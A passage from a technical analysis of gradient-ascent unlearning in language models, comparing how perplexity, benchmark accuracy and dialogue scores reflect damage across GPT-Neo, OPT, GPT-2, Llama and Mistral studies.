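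| | "Wind entered" | "Rain stopped" |
|---|---|---|
| First token, original | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Second token, original | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| **Whole option, original** | **0.30** | **0.24** |
| First token, $T=2$ | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Second token, $T=2$ | 0.12 | 0.55 |
| **Whole option, $T=2$** | **0.07** | **0.25** |

At $T=2$, "Wind" is still more likely than "Rain", and "entered" and "stopped" are still the most likely verbs in their positions. But the model now assigns a higher probability to the wrong alternative. Flattening raised the probability of all 50 other verbs after "Wind", so "entered" lost much more probability than "stopped", which had only one other verb in its position.

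*Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the general formula. In terms of temperature, the new probability of a sequence $x$ is

$$r(x) = \frac{p(x)^{1/T}}{\prod_t Z_t(x_{<t})}, \qquad Z_t(x_{<t}) = \sum_v p(v\mid x_{<t})^{1/T}$$

Ranking the sequences by the numerator alone would keep their original order. The denominator contains one normalising factor per token, and each factor depends on the tokens before it, so two sequences generally have different denominators.

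The same thing happens when temperature sharpens a distribution. In an example from *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025), the sequence "ab" has a weight of 0.40, "ba" and "bb" have 0.25 each, and "aa" has zero. Squaring the weights of whole sequences favours "a" as the first token, by 0.160 to 0.125, but a temperature of 1/2 squares token by token, which favours "b" by 0.250 to 0.160. Karan and Du call it a common misconception that the two procedures are equivalent.

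COPA's alternatives are whole sentences. If the scorer compares their likelihoods, the COPA score can fall even when every single-token ranking is intact. This is separate from the effect of option length, since both alternatives in the candle example have two tokens.

### The ceiling on flattening

Flattening can only do limited damage to perplexity. Mattei and Loureiro prove that the average loss on a fixed set of predictions is a convex function of $\beta = 1/T$, which means that its curve never rises above a straight line drawn between two of its points. One such point is the original model, at $\beta = 1$. The other is the limit of complete flattening, at $\beta = 0$, where every token has probability $1/V$ and the loss is $\ln V$. For any temperature above 1, the loss therefore satisfies

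$$L(\beta) \le (1-\beta)\ln V + \beta L(1)$$

Exponentiating both sides turns this into a limit on perplexity, where $P$ is the original perplexity:

$$\text{perplexity at temperature } T \;\le\; V^{\,1-1/T}\, P^{\,1/T}$$

For a model with the GPT-2 tokenizer and an original perplexity of 20, the limit is about 1,000 at $T=2$ and 23,000 at $T=10$. As the temperature grows, the limit approaches the vocabulary size, 50,257, but never exceeds it. The same holds for any model that starts out better than a uniform guesser. Mixing the model's probabilities with a uniform distribution also flattens them, and the same limit applies, with the model's share of the mixture in place of $1/T$.

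The argument also applies to each token separately, so it holds even if unlearning flattens some contexts more than others. If the original model gave a true token a probability above $1/V$, flattening never lowers it below $1/V$. An average loss above $\ln V$ requires at least one token with a loss above $\ln V$, which means a probability below $1/V$. A perplexity higher than the vocabulary size therefore means that the model is confidently wrong on at least some tokens. Healthy models make such errors too, but too rarely and too mildly to raise the average this far.

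Some published results are far worse than uniform guessing. *Forgetting-MarI* (2025) reports 26.9 bits per byte for a GPT-2 model after gradient ascent, while a uniform guess with the same tokenizer gives about 4.6 on *The Pile*.

However, a model can be confidently wrong even when its perplexity is below the vocabulary size. In the 100-token text, ten tokens with probability $10^{-30}$ gave a perplexity of only 14,800, and it took twelve to exceed the vocabulary size of 50,257.

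A very high perplexity also doesn't show how the model distributes probability among the other tokens. If a model assigns almost no probability to the true token and spreads the rest evenly among all the others, its perplexity is enormous although its entropy is close to the maximum. Checking whether the probability has instead concentrated on one token, as the squeezing effect predicts, requires measuring the entropy or reading the model's output.

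### Scores below chance

A model that knows nothing about the answers scores near chance. It can score reliably lower only if its choices are related to the right answers.

In the two-option address test, the model after GA picks "Road" over the correct answer, "Street". If it chose the wrong option for every forgotten address, it would score 0%, and anyone who knew this could recover all the addresses by choosing the other option each time. A model that had never seen the addresses would score about 50%. The goal on questions about the forget set is therefore chance-level accuracy, and a score far below that means the model still distinguishes the right answer from the wrong one.

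Xu and colleagues' data contain a similar reversal. They used a membership test, which uses a model's probabilities to guess whether a text was in its training data. It scores each text by the average log-probability of its least likely tokens. The result is the chance that a random forget text scores higher than a random retain text, so 50% means the scores don't separate the two groups. The result was 70.8% for the original Yi-6B model and 16.8% after 100 unlearning requests with gradient difference at the highest learning rate. An attacker who picked the lower-scoring text in each pair would then find the forget text 83.2% of the time, so the forget texts stood out more after unlearning than before.

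That doesn't mean the model could still recite them. Xu and colleagues warn that this test measures only how well the two groups separate. When they briefly retrained the model unlearned with plain GA at the same learning rate, its membership score rose from 26.1% to 74.5%, but its token accuracy on the forget text reached only 2.1%.

With four options, avoiding a bad model's answers gains much less. If the model scores 0%, its choice rules out one option, and a guess among the other three is right 33% of the time. One of Jang and colleagues' collapsed models scored 16.6% on ARC-Challenge. On about 300 questions, random guessing would score between 20% and 30% in 95% of runs, so the low score is probably not due to bad luck. But guessing among the options this model didn't choose would be right only 27.8% of the time.

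A damaged model's answers can also correlate with the correct ones even if it has no knowledge of science. For example, if it tends to pick short options and the correct ones tend to be longer, it will score below chance.

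## What did the GPT-Neo experiments find?

Jang and colleagues set the pattern for many later unlearning studies. They chose passages that a model had memorised, ran gradient ascent (GA) until it no longer reproduced them, and then tested its other abilities. They used GPT-Neo models with 125M, 1.3B and 2.7B parameters.

The passages came from the Training Data Extraction Challenge, a public set of 15,000 excerpts from *The Pile* that trained models reproduce fairly easily. Each passage was 200 tokens long. In the main experiment, the researchers made each model forget 32 passages at once, and they repeated this with five random samples for each model size. Every update used all 32 passages, so one pass over the forget set was one update.

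### The stopping rule

GA has no natural end point, so Jang and colleagues used two scores to decide when a passage counts as forgotten. Memorisation accuracy is the share of tokens in the passage that the model ranks first, given the tokens before them. Extraction likelihood measures how much of the passage the model can recite. The model is given openings of the passage of different lengths and continues each one. The score is the average share of ten-token strings in these continuations that also occur in the rest of the real passage.

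They computed both scores on 10,000 excerpts that the models had never seen, and stopped GA once the forget set's scores fell below the averages for those excerpts. For the 125M model, memorisation accuracy had to fall from 77.4% to below 29.9%, and extraction likelihood from 30.9% to below 5.0%. The 2.7B model had memorised more of its passages, with a memorisation accuracy of 93.4% and an extraction likelihood of 70.4%, but it needed an average of only 10.8 updates, compared with 17.2 for the 125M model.

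The GPT-Neo experiments measured utility by averaging accuracy on nine tests, including LAMBADA and COPA. The models also generated replies for four dialogue datasets. These were scored by F1, which measures how much the words of a reply overlap with those of a person's reply, from 0 to 100. An appendix gives perplexity on 500 samples from *The Pile* and WikiText.

| Model | Nine-task accuracy (%) | Dialogue F1 | Perplexity, *The Pile* | Perplexity, WikiText |
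|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 43.4 → 39.9 | 9.4 → 2.6 | 17.83 → 577.56 | 38.27 → 1,986.07 |
| 1.3B | 49.8 → 49.7 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 11.46 → 15.83 | 18.63 → 26.82 |
| 2.7B | 52.3 → 51.9 | 11.5 → 11.1 | 10.44 → 17.93 | 16.15 → 21.13 |

All the measures got worse for the smallest model, but by very different amounts. Accuracy fell by 3.5 points, dialogue F1 fell by almost three quarters, and WikiText perplexity rose to 52 times its original value.

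At 1.3B, GA did harm that doesn't show up in the accuracy column. WikiText perplexity rose by 44%, which means that the probability of the correct token fell by about 30% on (geometric) average, and dialogue F1 fell by a quarter.

Even the two perplexity measures rank the larger models differently. Perplexity on WikiText rose less for the 2.7B model than for the 1.3B model (31% against 44%), but on *The Pile* it rose more (72% against 38%).

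Much of the damage to the 125M model came late in unlearning. Jang and colleagues also tested it after an average of 11 updates, when the targeted passages had become harder to extract from it than from an OPT model of the same size trained on deduplicated data. Accuracy was then 42.6%, dialogue F1 was 8.0 and WikiText perplexity was 75. After about six more updates, perplexity had risen to 1,986 and F1 had fallen to 2.6. One would expect this from a loss whose gradient grows as the text becomes less likely.

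### Five runs behind one average

The paper also lists every run separately, and matching the entries in its two tables gives accuracy and dialogue scores for the same models. These are the five 125M runs with 32 passages each:

| Run | LAMBADA (%) | COPA (%) | PubMedQA (%) | Nine-task average (%) | Dialogue F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 37.6 | 62 | 57.6 | 43.4 | 9.4 |
| A | 42.3 | 56 | 57.6 | 42.0 | 1.5 |
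| B | 17.1 | 53 | 57.6 | 38.0 | 0.0 |
| C | 45.6 | 50 | 57.6 | 41.5 | 7.1 |
| D | 2.6 | 59 | 46.8 | 35.9 | 2.1 |
| E | 44.5 | 54 | 57.6 | 42.0 | 2.2 |

LAMBADA scores rose in three runs and collapsed in one. Runs A and E lost only 1.4 points on the nine-task average because their LAMBADA gains partly offset losses on other tasks, but the models could barely hold a conversation any more. Run C had a slightly lower average than either but kept most of its dialogue score.

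PubMedQA scores hardly changed after unlearning. This test asks for a yes, no or maybe answer to questions about medical research. The 125M model scored exactly 57.6% before unlearning and in 14 of the 25 runs afterwards, across all forget set sizes, probably because it gave the same answer to every question. If so, the test can't detect damage to this model, because the model couldn't do the task before unlearning either.

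COPA is a noisy measure here. The scores are nearly all whole percentages, which fits a validation set of about 100 questions. With so few questions, random guessing would score between 40% and 60% in 95% of runs, so the original model's 62% is only just outside that range.

In a 125M run with eight passages, LAMBADA accuracy fell from 37.6% to 1.3% while COPA accuracy rose from 62% to 65%. The COPA gain is only three more correct answers, so it isn't evidence that unlearning improved the model's causal reasoning. But 65% is still above what guessing would normally produce. Apparently the model could still often pick the more plausible of two given sentences, even though it almost never predicted the missing word from among 50,257 tokens.

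The same run also had the highest ARC-Challenge score of the 125M runs, 24.4%, up from 22.0%. Random guessing scores 25% on this test, so a model that starts below that can score higher just by losing whatever made it choose badly.

### When LAMBADA goes up

Jang and colleagues highlight the gains on LAMBADA as a surprising benefit of unlearning. The largest gains were 8.0 points for the 125M model, 10.1 for the 1.3B model and 7.9 for the 2.7B model. LAMBADA's test set has more than 5,000 passages, so gains this large can't be sampling noise.

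At the two larger sizes, however, the run with the highest LAMBADA score also had the worst dialogue score.

| Run with 32 passages | 1.3B: LAMBADA (%) | 1.3B: dialogue F1 | 2.7B: LAMBADA (%) | 2.7B: dialogue F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 57.4 | 11.5 | 62.2 | 11.5 |
| 1 | 63.2 | 9.6 | 68.2 | 10.1 |
| 2 | 50.9 | 10.8 | 56.9 | 11.3 |
| 3 | 64.8 | 9.6 | 65.8 | 12.1 |
| 4 | 67.5 | 5.8 | 70.1 | 8.9 |
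| 5 | 63.9 | 6.5 | 61.6 | 13.0 |

Of the five 1.3B runs, the only one whose LAMBADA score fell had the best dialogue score. At 125M, however, run C had the best scores on both LAMBADA and dialogue.

The paper doesn't establish why LAMBADA scores improve, but it cites earlier work in which deliberate forgetting helped image classifiers learn better features. Another possibility is that GA pushes the model towards repeating itself, which could help it guess the missing word because that word usually appears earlier in the passage. The model could then score higher and still write worse text. None of the experiments tested this explanation.

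### Larger forget sets and different kinds of text

When the models were made to forget 128 passages at once, the results became much worse and much less predictable. The 125M model's LAMBADA accuracy fell below 7% in all five runs. The 2.7B model kept a nine-task average of 50.2% in one run but collapsed to 34.8% in another that used the same settings and different passages. The table breaks down the collapsed run.

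| Test | Before (%) | After (%) | Random guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 62.2 | 0.4 | about 0 |
| HellaSwag | 40.8 | 26.0 | 25 |
| WinoGrande | 56.4 | 51.6 | 50 |
| COPA | 75.0 | 57.7 | 50 |
| PIQA | 73.0 | 54.2 | 50 |
| ARC-Easy | 59.6 | 29.0 | 25 |
| ARC-Challenge | 25.4 | 16.6 | 25 |
| MathQA | 21.4 | 20.0 | 20 |
| PubMedQA | 57.0 | 57.9 | 33 |

Accuracy fell by 62 points on LAMBADA and only 17 on COPA, but both ended near chance. COPA lost less because it started closer to chance. The average across nine tasks was 34.8%, only slightly above the roughly 31% that guessing would give, even though it was about two thirds of the original average.

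Some tests collapse before others. In a 1.3B run with 128 passages, LAMBADA fell from 57.4% to 2.2%, while COPA only fell from 70% to 69% and WinoGrande stayed at 54.8%. HellaSwag and PIQA fell most of the way to chance. If the study had used only COPA and WinoGrande, the run would have looked like a success.

After the 125M model forgot a single passage, its LAMBADA score ranged from 24.9% to 44.9%, depending on the passage.

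Jang and colleagues tested this more systematically by having the 1.3B model forget eight passages from one kind of text at a time, for ten passes each. Forgetting Enron emails, which were mostly lists of email addresses, lowered average accuracy by 0.4 points, while forgetting background sections from patents lowered it by 4.5 points. English prose generally did more harm than structured text such as code and address lists. That fits the account of spillover above, because prose shares more with the text in the tests than address lists do. Results still varied widely within one kind of text. After forgetting ordinary web pages, the model scored between 30.7% and 66.3% on LAMBADA.

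Splitting the 128 passages into four groups of 32 and unlearning one group at a time helped a great deal, and average accuracy hardly fell. The later groups took only one or two passes each, perhaps because the passages resemble one another.

### Did the probabilities only soften?

Jang and colleagues left perplexity out of their main results because they thought it exaggerated the damage. They believed that GA flattens the model's predictions, which would inevitably raise perplexity. But the nine tests showed little degradation, so they reasoned that the most likely token can't have changed much. They called for more research into this explanation.

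LAMBADA is a good test of this idea because an answer counts only if the model ranks the right word first. Softening keeps the ranking, so the score should stay the same. At 1.3B, the score ranged from 50.9% to 67.5% after unlearning, compared with 57.4% before. The model's first choice must therefore have changed on at least 6.5% of passages in one run and at least 10.1% in another. The true figures are probably higher, since passages the model newly got right offset those it newly got wrong. In run D at 125M, the first choice changed on at least 35% of passages.

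At 1.3B, average accuracy barely moved, from 49.8% to 49.7%, partly because changes on individual tests cancelled out. Over the five runs, LAMBADA rose by an average of 4.7 points and ARC-Easy fell by an average of 2.9. The average of the eight tests other than LAMBADA fell from 48.8% to 48.2%. This is still a small loss, but the model's top predictions were clearly less stable than the overall average suggests.

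The dialogue scores are harder to interpret because they depend on how the models chose each token. In the extraction tests, the models always chose the most probable token. If they did the same in dialogue, softening would not have changed their replies, so it could not fully explain the drop in F1 from 9.4 to 2.6 at 125M. If they sampled tokens according to their probabilities, flatter predictions would have made the replies more random. In run B, F1 was 0.0, so the replies shared almost no words with what people had written, not even common ones like "is" or "you".

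Samples of the unlearned models' writing also suggest that unlearning changed which token the models ranked first. Jang and colleagues had a model continue a painter's blog notice that it had been trained to forget, always taking the most probable next token. Before unlearning, this procedure reproduced the original text word for word. Afterward, the model wrote repeatedly that it had been working on something for a while. Unlearning was meant to change the output, but softening the probabilities without reordering them would not have done so.

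If the WikiText figures are per token, flattening could in principle have produced the perplexity of 1,986, which is far below the 50,257 of a uniform guesser. By the limit given earlier, applying the same temperature to every prediction would require a temperature of at least 2.2. The models may well have become less certain in many contexts, but the results contradict the second half of the explanation, that the top token hardly changed.

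### Gradient difference and the inverted hinge loss

Cha and colleagues used the same three models and the same kind of forget set to compare GA with two methods that also train on a retain set. The first was gradient difference (GD), and the second replaces GD's ascent term with their inverted hinge loss, whose gradient shrinks as the unwanted token becomes unlikely. They used WikiText as the retain set, so they measured perplexity on *The Pile* instead. Their GA figures match those of Jang and colleagues, whose paper shares two authors with theirs, and are not an independent test of GA.

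| Model and method | Accuracy (%) | Dialogue F1 | Perplexity, *The Pile* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125M, before | 43.4 | 9.4 | 17.8 |
| GA | 39.9 | 2.6 | 577.8 |
| GD | 42.4 | 5.9 | 54.2 |
| Inverted hinge | 42.3 | 10.3 | 18.1 |
| 1.3B, before | 49.8 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| GA | 49.7 | 8.5 | 15.8 |
| GD | 48.4 | 12.7 | 10.8 |
| Inverted hinge | 48.4 | 12.5 | 11.0 |
| 2.7B, before | 52.3 | 11.5 | 10.4 |
| GA | 51.9 | 11.1 | 17.9 |
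| GD | 51.8 | 12.7 | 17.9 |
| Inverted hinge | 51.8 | 12.9 | 10.7 |

At 125M parameters, GD and the inverted hinge loss produce models with nearly the same accuracy, but the GD model has three times the perplexity and little more than half the dialogue score. Perplexity and dialogue scores both show that only the inverted hinge loss model is nearly intact, a difference that doesn't appear in the accuracy results.

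At 1.3B, GA has the highest accuracy of the three methods but the worst perplexity and dialogue score. The gain on LAMBADA accounts for about half a point of its 1.3-point accuracy lead.

At 2.7B, GD and GA have exactly the same perplexity, although GD's dialogue score is better. The match may be a coincidence or a copying error. If the figures are correct, the retain set improved the model's dialogue but not its predictions on *The Pile*.

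Cha and colleagues also tried LoRA, a training method that uses less compute. It freezes the original weights and trains only small added matrices, here about 1% of the parameters. With GD, LoRA did considerably more harm, lowering accuracy by 2.6 points at 125M, 4.8 at 1.3B and 6.4 at 2.7B. So the finding that larger models withstand unlearning better depends on the training method, although the smallest model also had the least accuracy to lose.

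Three of the LoRA variants tested on the 125M model are useful for comparing the measures. One uses the inverted hinge loss alone. The other two initialize the LoRA matrices from the weights that matter most for the forget set, then train with either GD or the inverted hinge loss.

| LoRA variant, 125M | Accuracy (%) | Dialogue F1 | Perplexity, *The Pile* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GD, special start | 42.0 | 6.5 | 89.5 |
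| Inverted hinge, ordinary start | 41.9 | 6.0 | 32.9 |
| Inverted hinge, special start | 42.2 | 10.1 | 24.0 |

All three models have about the same accuracy. The first two have similar dialogue scores despite very different perplexities, and the one with the much higher perplexity scores slightly better. Perplexity therefore isn't a reliable stand-in for dialogue quality either.

### Repeating the experiment

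Two other groups reran GA on GPT-Neo as a baseline for their own methods. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Learn while Unlearn*, removed 128 passages at once. Lee, Rim and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting Privacy Through Approximating Optimal Parameters for Sequence Unlearning in Language Models*, removed 32, as in the original experiment. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Study | Model | Memorisation accuracy at the end (%) | Nine-task accuracy (%) | Dialogue F1 |
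|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, 32 passages | 125M | 45.7 | 43.5 → 40.8 | 10.0 → 8.0 |
| | 1.3B | 47.3 | 49.7 → 49.2 | 12.3 → 11.5 |
| | 2.7B | 44.8 | 52.2 → 51.9 | 12.3 → 12.3 |
| Jang and colleagues, 32 passages | 125M | 27.4 | 43.4 → 39.9 | 9.4 → 2.6 |
| | 1.3B | 30.4 | 49.8 → 49.7 | 11.5 → 8.5 |
| | 2.7B | 31.0 | 52.3 → 51.9 | 11.5 → 11.1 |
| Tang and colleagues, 128 passages | 125M | 19.1 | 43.5 → 35.1 | 10.0 → 3.7 |
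| | 1.3B | 8.1 | 49.7 → 34.0 | 12.3 → 0.1 |
| | 2.7B | 18.7 | 52.4 → 34.0 | 12.3 → 5.4 |

Before unlearning, the studies' accuracy scores for the same models agree to within 0.2 points, but their dialogue scores differ by up to 0.8. These differences show how closely the studies can be compared.

Lee and colleagues saw milder damage mainly because they stopped earlier. They computed the thresholds on a version of *The Pile* without its copyrighted parts, which made them much higher. At 125M, the threshold for memorisation accuracy was 48.7% instead of 29.9%, and runs took 10.4 passes on average instead of 17.2. The results are close to those of the original study at its own earlier stopping point, where dialogue F1 was 8.0 after 11 updates.

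The LAMBADA results were again odd. In one of the 125M runs, the LAMBADA score rose from 37.6% to 48.8% while dialogue F1 fell from 10.0 to 5.3, the lowest of the five runs. In another, the LAMBADA score fell to 7.3% but dialogue F1 was still 8.6. At 1.3B too, the run with the highest LAMBADA score had the lowest dialogue F1.

Tang and colleagues found far more damage, especially in the larger models. Their stopping rule doesn't explain this, because a looser limit should have ended the runs sooner and reduced the damage. They allowed a memorisation accuracy of 59.94%, citing the original study, which used 29.94%. But GA pushed accuracy far below the limit, and one 1.3B run reached zero after a single pass. That would happen if each pass contained many updates and the researchers checked the scores only at the end of a pass. Jang and colleagues had warned that batches smaller than the forget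 set harm general ability.

The individual runs show how misleading an average perplexity can be:

| 2.7B run, 128 passages | LAMBADA (%) | Nine-task accuracy (%) | Dialogue F1 | Perplexity, *The Pile* | Perplexity, WikiText |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 62.3 | 52.4 | 12.3 | 12.0 | 16.2 |
| 1 | 7.9 | 35.1 | 8.8 | 39.2 | 79.9 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 35.1 | 8.2 | 66.4 | 166.8 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 34.8 | 5.8 | 111.2 | 370.8 |
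| 4 | 0.0 | 31.9 | 0.2 | over 10,000 | over 10,000 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 32.9 | 3.7 | 227.1 | 398.6 |

Tang and colleagues report an average perplexity of 4,926 on *The Pile* for these five runs. Four runs were below 230, so the other must have had a perplexity of about 24,000, which accounts for nearly all of the average. The median is 111. The original study's figure of 1,986 is also an average over runs. The study does not list the individual perplexities, so one or two very bad runs may explain it.

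Run 1 showed the reverse of the original study's result at 1.3B. Its accuracy fell most of the way to chance, while its WikiText perplexity rose only to 80, about five times its original value. Between run 1 and run 4, accuracy fell by another 3.2 points, while perplexity on *The Pile* rose more than 600-fold. Once accuracy is this close to chance, it is a poor measure of how much of the model's ability remains.

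A low perplexity didn't guarantee good dialogue either. The 125M run that did best on both perplexity measures had a WikiText perplexity of 438 and a LAMBADA score of 44.8%, again above the original model's, but its dialogue F1 was 1.0. Another run had a dialogue F1 of 6.2, with a WikiText perplexity of 2,397 and a LAMBADA score of 2.0%.

Tang and colleagues also measured entropy, which fell after GA from 4.1 to 0.7 at 125M and from 4.7 to 0.5 at 2.7B. These figures appear to describe the variety of words in the models' writing, not the uncertainty of their predictions, so the drop is probably not direct evidence against softening. The original 2.7B model could recite its passages almost perfectly, so it must have given each next token a high probability, yet it had the highest entropy of all. The low values after GA therefore reflect repetition. One model continued a forgotten conference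 announcement with "the the the". Its top prediction had certainly changed, but the entropy figures don't show how much probability it gave to "the".

GPT-Neo may be unusually robust. When Lee and colleagues ran GA on OPT models, average accuracy at 2.7B fell from 53.8% to 37.0%, and dialogue F1 fell from 13.7 to 1.2. The OPT runs ended at a lower memorisation accuracy than their GPT-Neo runs, 34.1% against 44.8% at this size. That difference can't fully explain OPT's larger losses, because GPT-Neo 2.7B reached a memorisation accuracy of 31.0% in the original study and lost only 0.4 points of average accuracy. Lee and colleagues suspect that duplicated text in GPT-Neo's training data helped it keep its abilities.

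OPT also did badly when it unlearned the passages in groups. The 2.7B model's accuracy and dialogue F1 both reached their lowest point after the second group of 32, and its dialogue F1 was 0.47 after the tenth. In the original study, GPT-Neo lost almost no accuracy over four such groups.

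## Does the pattern hold in later models and methods?

The passages GPT-Neo was trained to forget were only 200 tokens long. Later studies tested unlearning on much more text, often large parts of a novel, and used Llama and Mistral models as well as older ones. Several report both WikiText perplexity and multiple-choice accuracy for the same unlearned model.

### Worse than a uniform guess

*Forgetting-MarI* tested GPT-2 Large (774M parameters) on *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban*. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the whole book and then made it forget 10% of the sentences. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy on only the remaining 90%.

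| GPT-2 Large | WikiText, bits per byte | WikiText, perplexity per word | ARC-Easy (%) | PIQA (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock model | 0.841 | 22.6 | 53 | 70 | 23 |
| Fine-tuned on the whole book | 0.925 | 30.8 | 46 | 66 | 23 |
| Fine-tuned on 90% only | 0.905 | 28.7 | 48 | 66 | 24 |
| GA | 26.895 | 2 × 10⁴³ | 24 | 53 | 25 |
| GD | 0.961 | 35.2 | 45 | 65 | 23 |
| KL-GA | 0.929 | 31.3 | 46 | 66 | 23 |
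| DPO | 0.939 | 32.4 | 46 | 65 | 23 |
| Forgetting-MarI | 0.917 | 29.9 | 46 | 66 | 23 |
| Random guessing | about 4.6 | | 25 | 50 | 25 |

Fine-tuning on the book lowered the model's ARC-Easy score by 7 points before any unlearning, so the second row is the right baseline for the methods.

After GA, ARC-Easy and PIQA are close to chance. To compare the perplexity with a uniform guess, one needs the number of tokens per byte, which the paper doesn't give. With the GPT-2 tokenizer's figure for *The Pile*, 0.29335, the perplexity per token is

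$$2^{26.895/0.29335} \approx 4\times10^{27}$$

A uniform guesser has a per-token perplexity of 50,257. WikiText contains no code, so its tokens are probably longer than those of *The Pile*, which would make the model's true per-token perplexity even higher. Either way, the model must be confidently wrong on many tokens. *Unlearners Can Lie* found further evidence of this in the entropy of an answer's first token, which dropped sharply when GA or NPO ran without a retain term.

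GA also has the highest MMLU score in the table. The stock model scores 23%, the same as a model that always picks the first option, so it probably had no MMLU ability to lose.

The four methods that barely change either measure all use the retain set. KL-GA combines GA with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on retain text. The paper's own method penalises the difference between the model's average predictions on the retain set and those on the retain and forget sets combined, instead of training the model to lower the probability of the forget text. Its measure of that difference can't exceed ln 2, so the loss can't grow without limit as GA's does.

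The same paper reports results for Llama-3.2-1B, which was fine-tuned on *Careless People*, a memoir published after the model's release, and then made to forget half the book. GA lowered PIQA from 71% to 63% and ARC-Easy from 59% to 42%, both still well above chance. HellaSwag fell from 48% to 30%, and MMLU from 30% to 23%. The paper reports no WikiText perplexity for this model. The losses were milder than GPT-2's, but they don't prove that Llama is more robust, because the book and the share of it to be forgotten also differed.

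### Similar perplexity, different accuracy

Two other studies used 400 segments of Harry Potter text, each up to 512 tokens long, as the forget set and fine-tuned the models on them before unlearning. Both measured WikiText perplexity and average benchmark accuracy without example questions in the prompt. Pang and colleagues tested OPT-2.7B and Llama-2-7B on nine benchmarks, where guessing would average about 36%. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives*, tested Mistral-7B on six benchmarks, where guessing would average 37.5%.

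| Model and method | WikiText perplexity | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-2.7B, before | 15.6 | 47.6 |
| GA | 1.1 × 10⁷¹ | 36.7 |
| GD | 16.2 | 46.9 |
| NPO | 19.7 | 46.4 |
| Llama-2-7B, before | 9.0 | 56.2 |
| GA | 47.3 | 50.9 |
| GD | 9.2 | 49.0 |
| NPO | 9.0 | 56.1 |
| Mistral-7B, before | 9.8 | 66.9 |
| GA | 48.1 | 35.6 |
| GD | 15.8 | 58.3 |
| NPO | 35.7 | 54.7 |
| Logit difference | 10.0 | 66.9 |

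OPT follows the pattern after GA, with accuracy near chance and extremely high perplexity. Llama and Mistral do not both follow it. GA raised perplexity about fivefold on each, but Llama lost 5 points of accuracy while Mistral fell slightly below chance. A perplexity of 48 therefore doesn't indicate whether a model can still answer most of what it could before or does no better than guessing.

Ji and colleagues also applied GA to a separate assistant model, with a retain term. Compared with plain GA, this method left Mistral with a higher perplexity, at 58.5, but its accuracy was 18 points higher, at 53.8%.

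On Llama, GD leaves perplexity almost unchanged, yet its accuracy is lower than GA's, so perplexity does not reflect the damage. This may be because the retain set consisted of ordinary web text, and training on it protected the model's predictions of running prose more than its ability to answer questions. However, Pang and colleagues copied these baseline figures from an earlier paper, and an error there is also possible.

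The logit-difference method in the last row doesn't modify the original model. Ji and colleagues train a small assistant model to memorize the forget text and to give every token the same probability on other text, then subtract a multiple of its logits from the original model's. This lowers the probability of the tokens that the assistant predicts. On unrelated text, the assistant's logits are ideally all equal, and subtracting the same number from every logit doesn't change the softmax. Mistral's accuracy and perplexity barely changed with this method.

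The smoothed gradient ascent of Pang and colleagues shows how the two measures recover as GA becomes less destructive. The method pairs each forget segment with three harmless texts, and a smoothing rate sets how much each counts. Negative rates strengthen the ascent but also add ordinary training on the harmless texts. These are the results for OPT-2.7B:

| Smoothing rate | Weight of the ascent | Weight of each harmless text | WikiText perplexity | Average accuracy (%) |
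|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain GA) | 1.00 | 0 | 1.1 × 10⁷¹ | 36.7 |
| −0.2 | 1.15 | 0.05 | 6.3 × 10⁷² | 36.8 |
| −0.4 | 1.30 | 0.10 | 6.9 × 10³⁰ | 38.8 |
| −0.8 | 1.60 | 0.20 | 1.3 million | 45.0 |
| −2 | 2.50 | 0.50 | 671,000 | 45.3 |

Between the first and third rows, perplexity improves by 40 orders of magnitude, but accuracy improves by only 2 points. In the last row, accuracy is within 2.3 points of the original, but perplexity is still 43,000 times the original value.

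That last perplexity is close to what uniform guessing would produce. The software used for these figures reports WikiText perplexity per word, and a word averages about 5.35 bytes, based on the GPT-2 table above. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, uniform guessing would give a perplexity per word of roughly 400,000 if tokens average 4.5 bytes, or 24 million if they average 3.4.

Some of the model's predictions are probably catastrophically wrong while the rest are fairly intact, since a model that had lost all ability to predict English could hardly score 45% on these benchmarks. If one word in six fell to a probability of $10^{-30}$ and the others stayed the same, the perplexity would be about this high. The failures could also be concentrated late in long passages, which WikiText contains and most benchmark questions don't.

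Accuracy and perplexity agree better when the damage is moderate and both measures cover the same material. *PreUnlearn* (2026) applied GA to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested it with questions written from WikiText passages, without showing it the passages. Accuracy fell by 9.3, 3.6 and 2.9 points on three groups of passages, and perplexity rose more in the groups where accuracy fell more. The test covers only one model and one method, and three groups are few for judging a correlation.

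### One request after another

People would make removal requests over time, so some studies unlearn several texts one after another. *Forgetting-MarI* unlearned the sentences about Hermione from GPT-2 Large, then those about Snape, then those about Ron. Each cell gives WikiText perplexity per word and ARC-Easy accuracy.

| Method | After Hermione | After Snape | After Ron |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL-GA | 33.7; 46.1% | 50.0; 46.2% | 3.4 × 10¹⁰; 44.6% |
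| GD | 46.3; 44.1% | 62.4; 43.1% | 61,550; 42.8% |
| DPO | 33.1; 46.4% | 35.6; 45.5% | 40.3; 46.2% |
| Forgetting-MarI | 29.5; 46.1% | 29.9; 45.2% | 38.5; 44.0% |

After the third request, KL-GA has a higher ARC-Easy score than Forgetting-MarI, although its perplexity is nearly a billion times higher. The ARC-Easy score does not reveal the jump in perplexity. Next-token accuracy on held-out text fell from 34.2% to 28.9% in the same step, a clear loss but small compared with the change in perplexity.

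The pattern looks different in Llama-3.2-1B, which was trained to unlearn three parts of *Careless People* in turn. Under KL-GA, its next-token accuracy on held-out text, meaning how often it ranked the right token first, fell from 16.3% after the first request to 2.4% after the third. Its accuracy on PIQA, where the model chooses the better of two given answers, fell only from 68.9% to 66.4%.

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding Copyright Infringement via Large Language Model Unlearning*, had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct forget ten books, one per step. They used MT-Bench as their second measure and did not measure perplexity. In MT-Bench, a language model grades a chatbot's answers to open questions on a scale up to 10, which tests the chatbot's writing directly.

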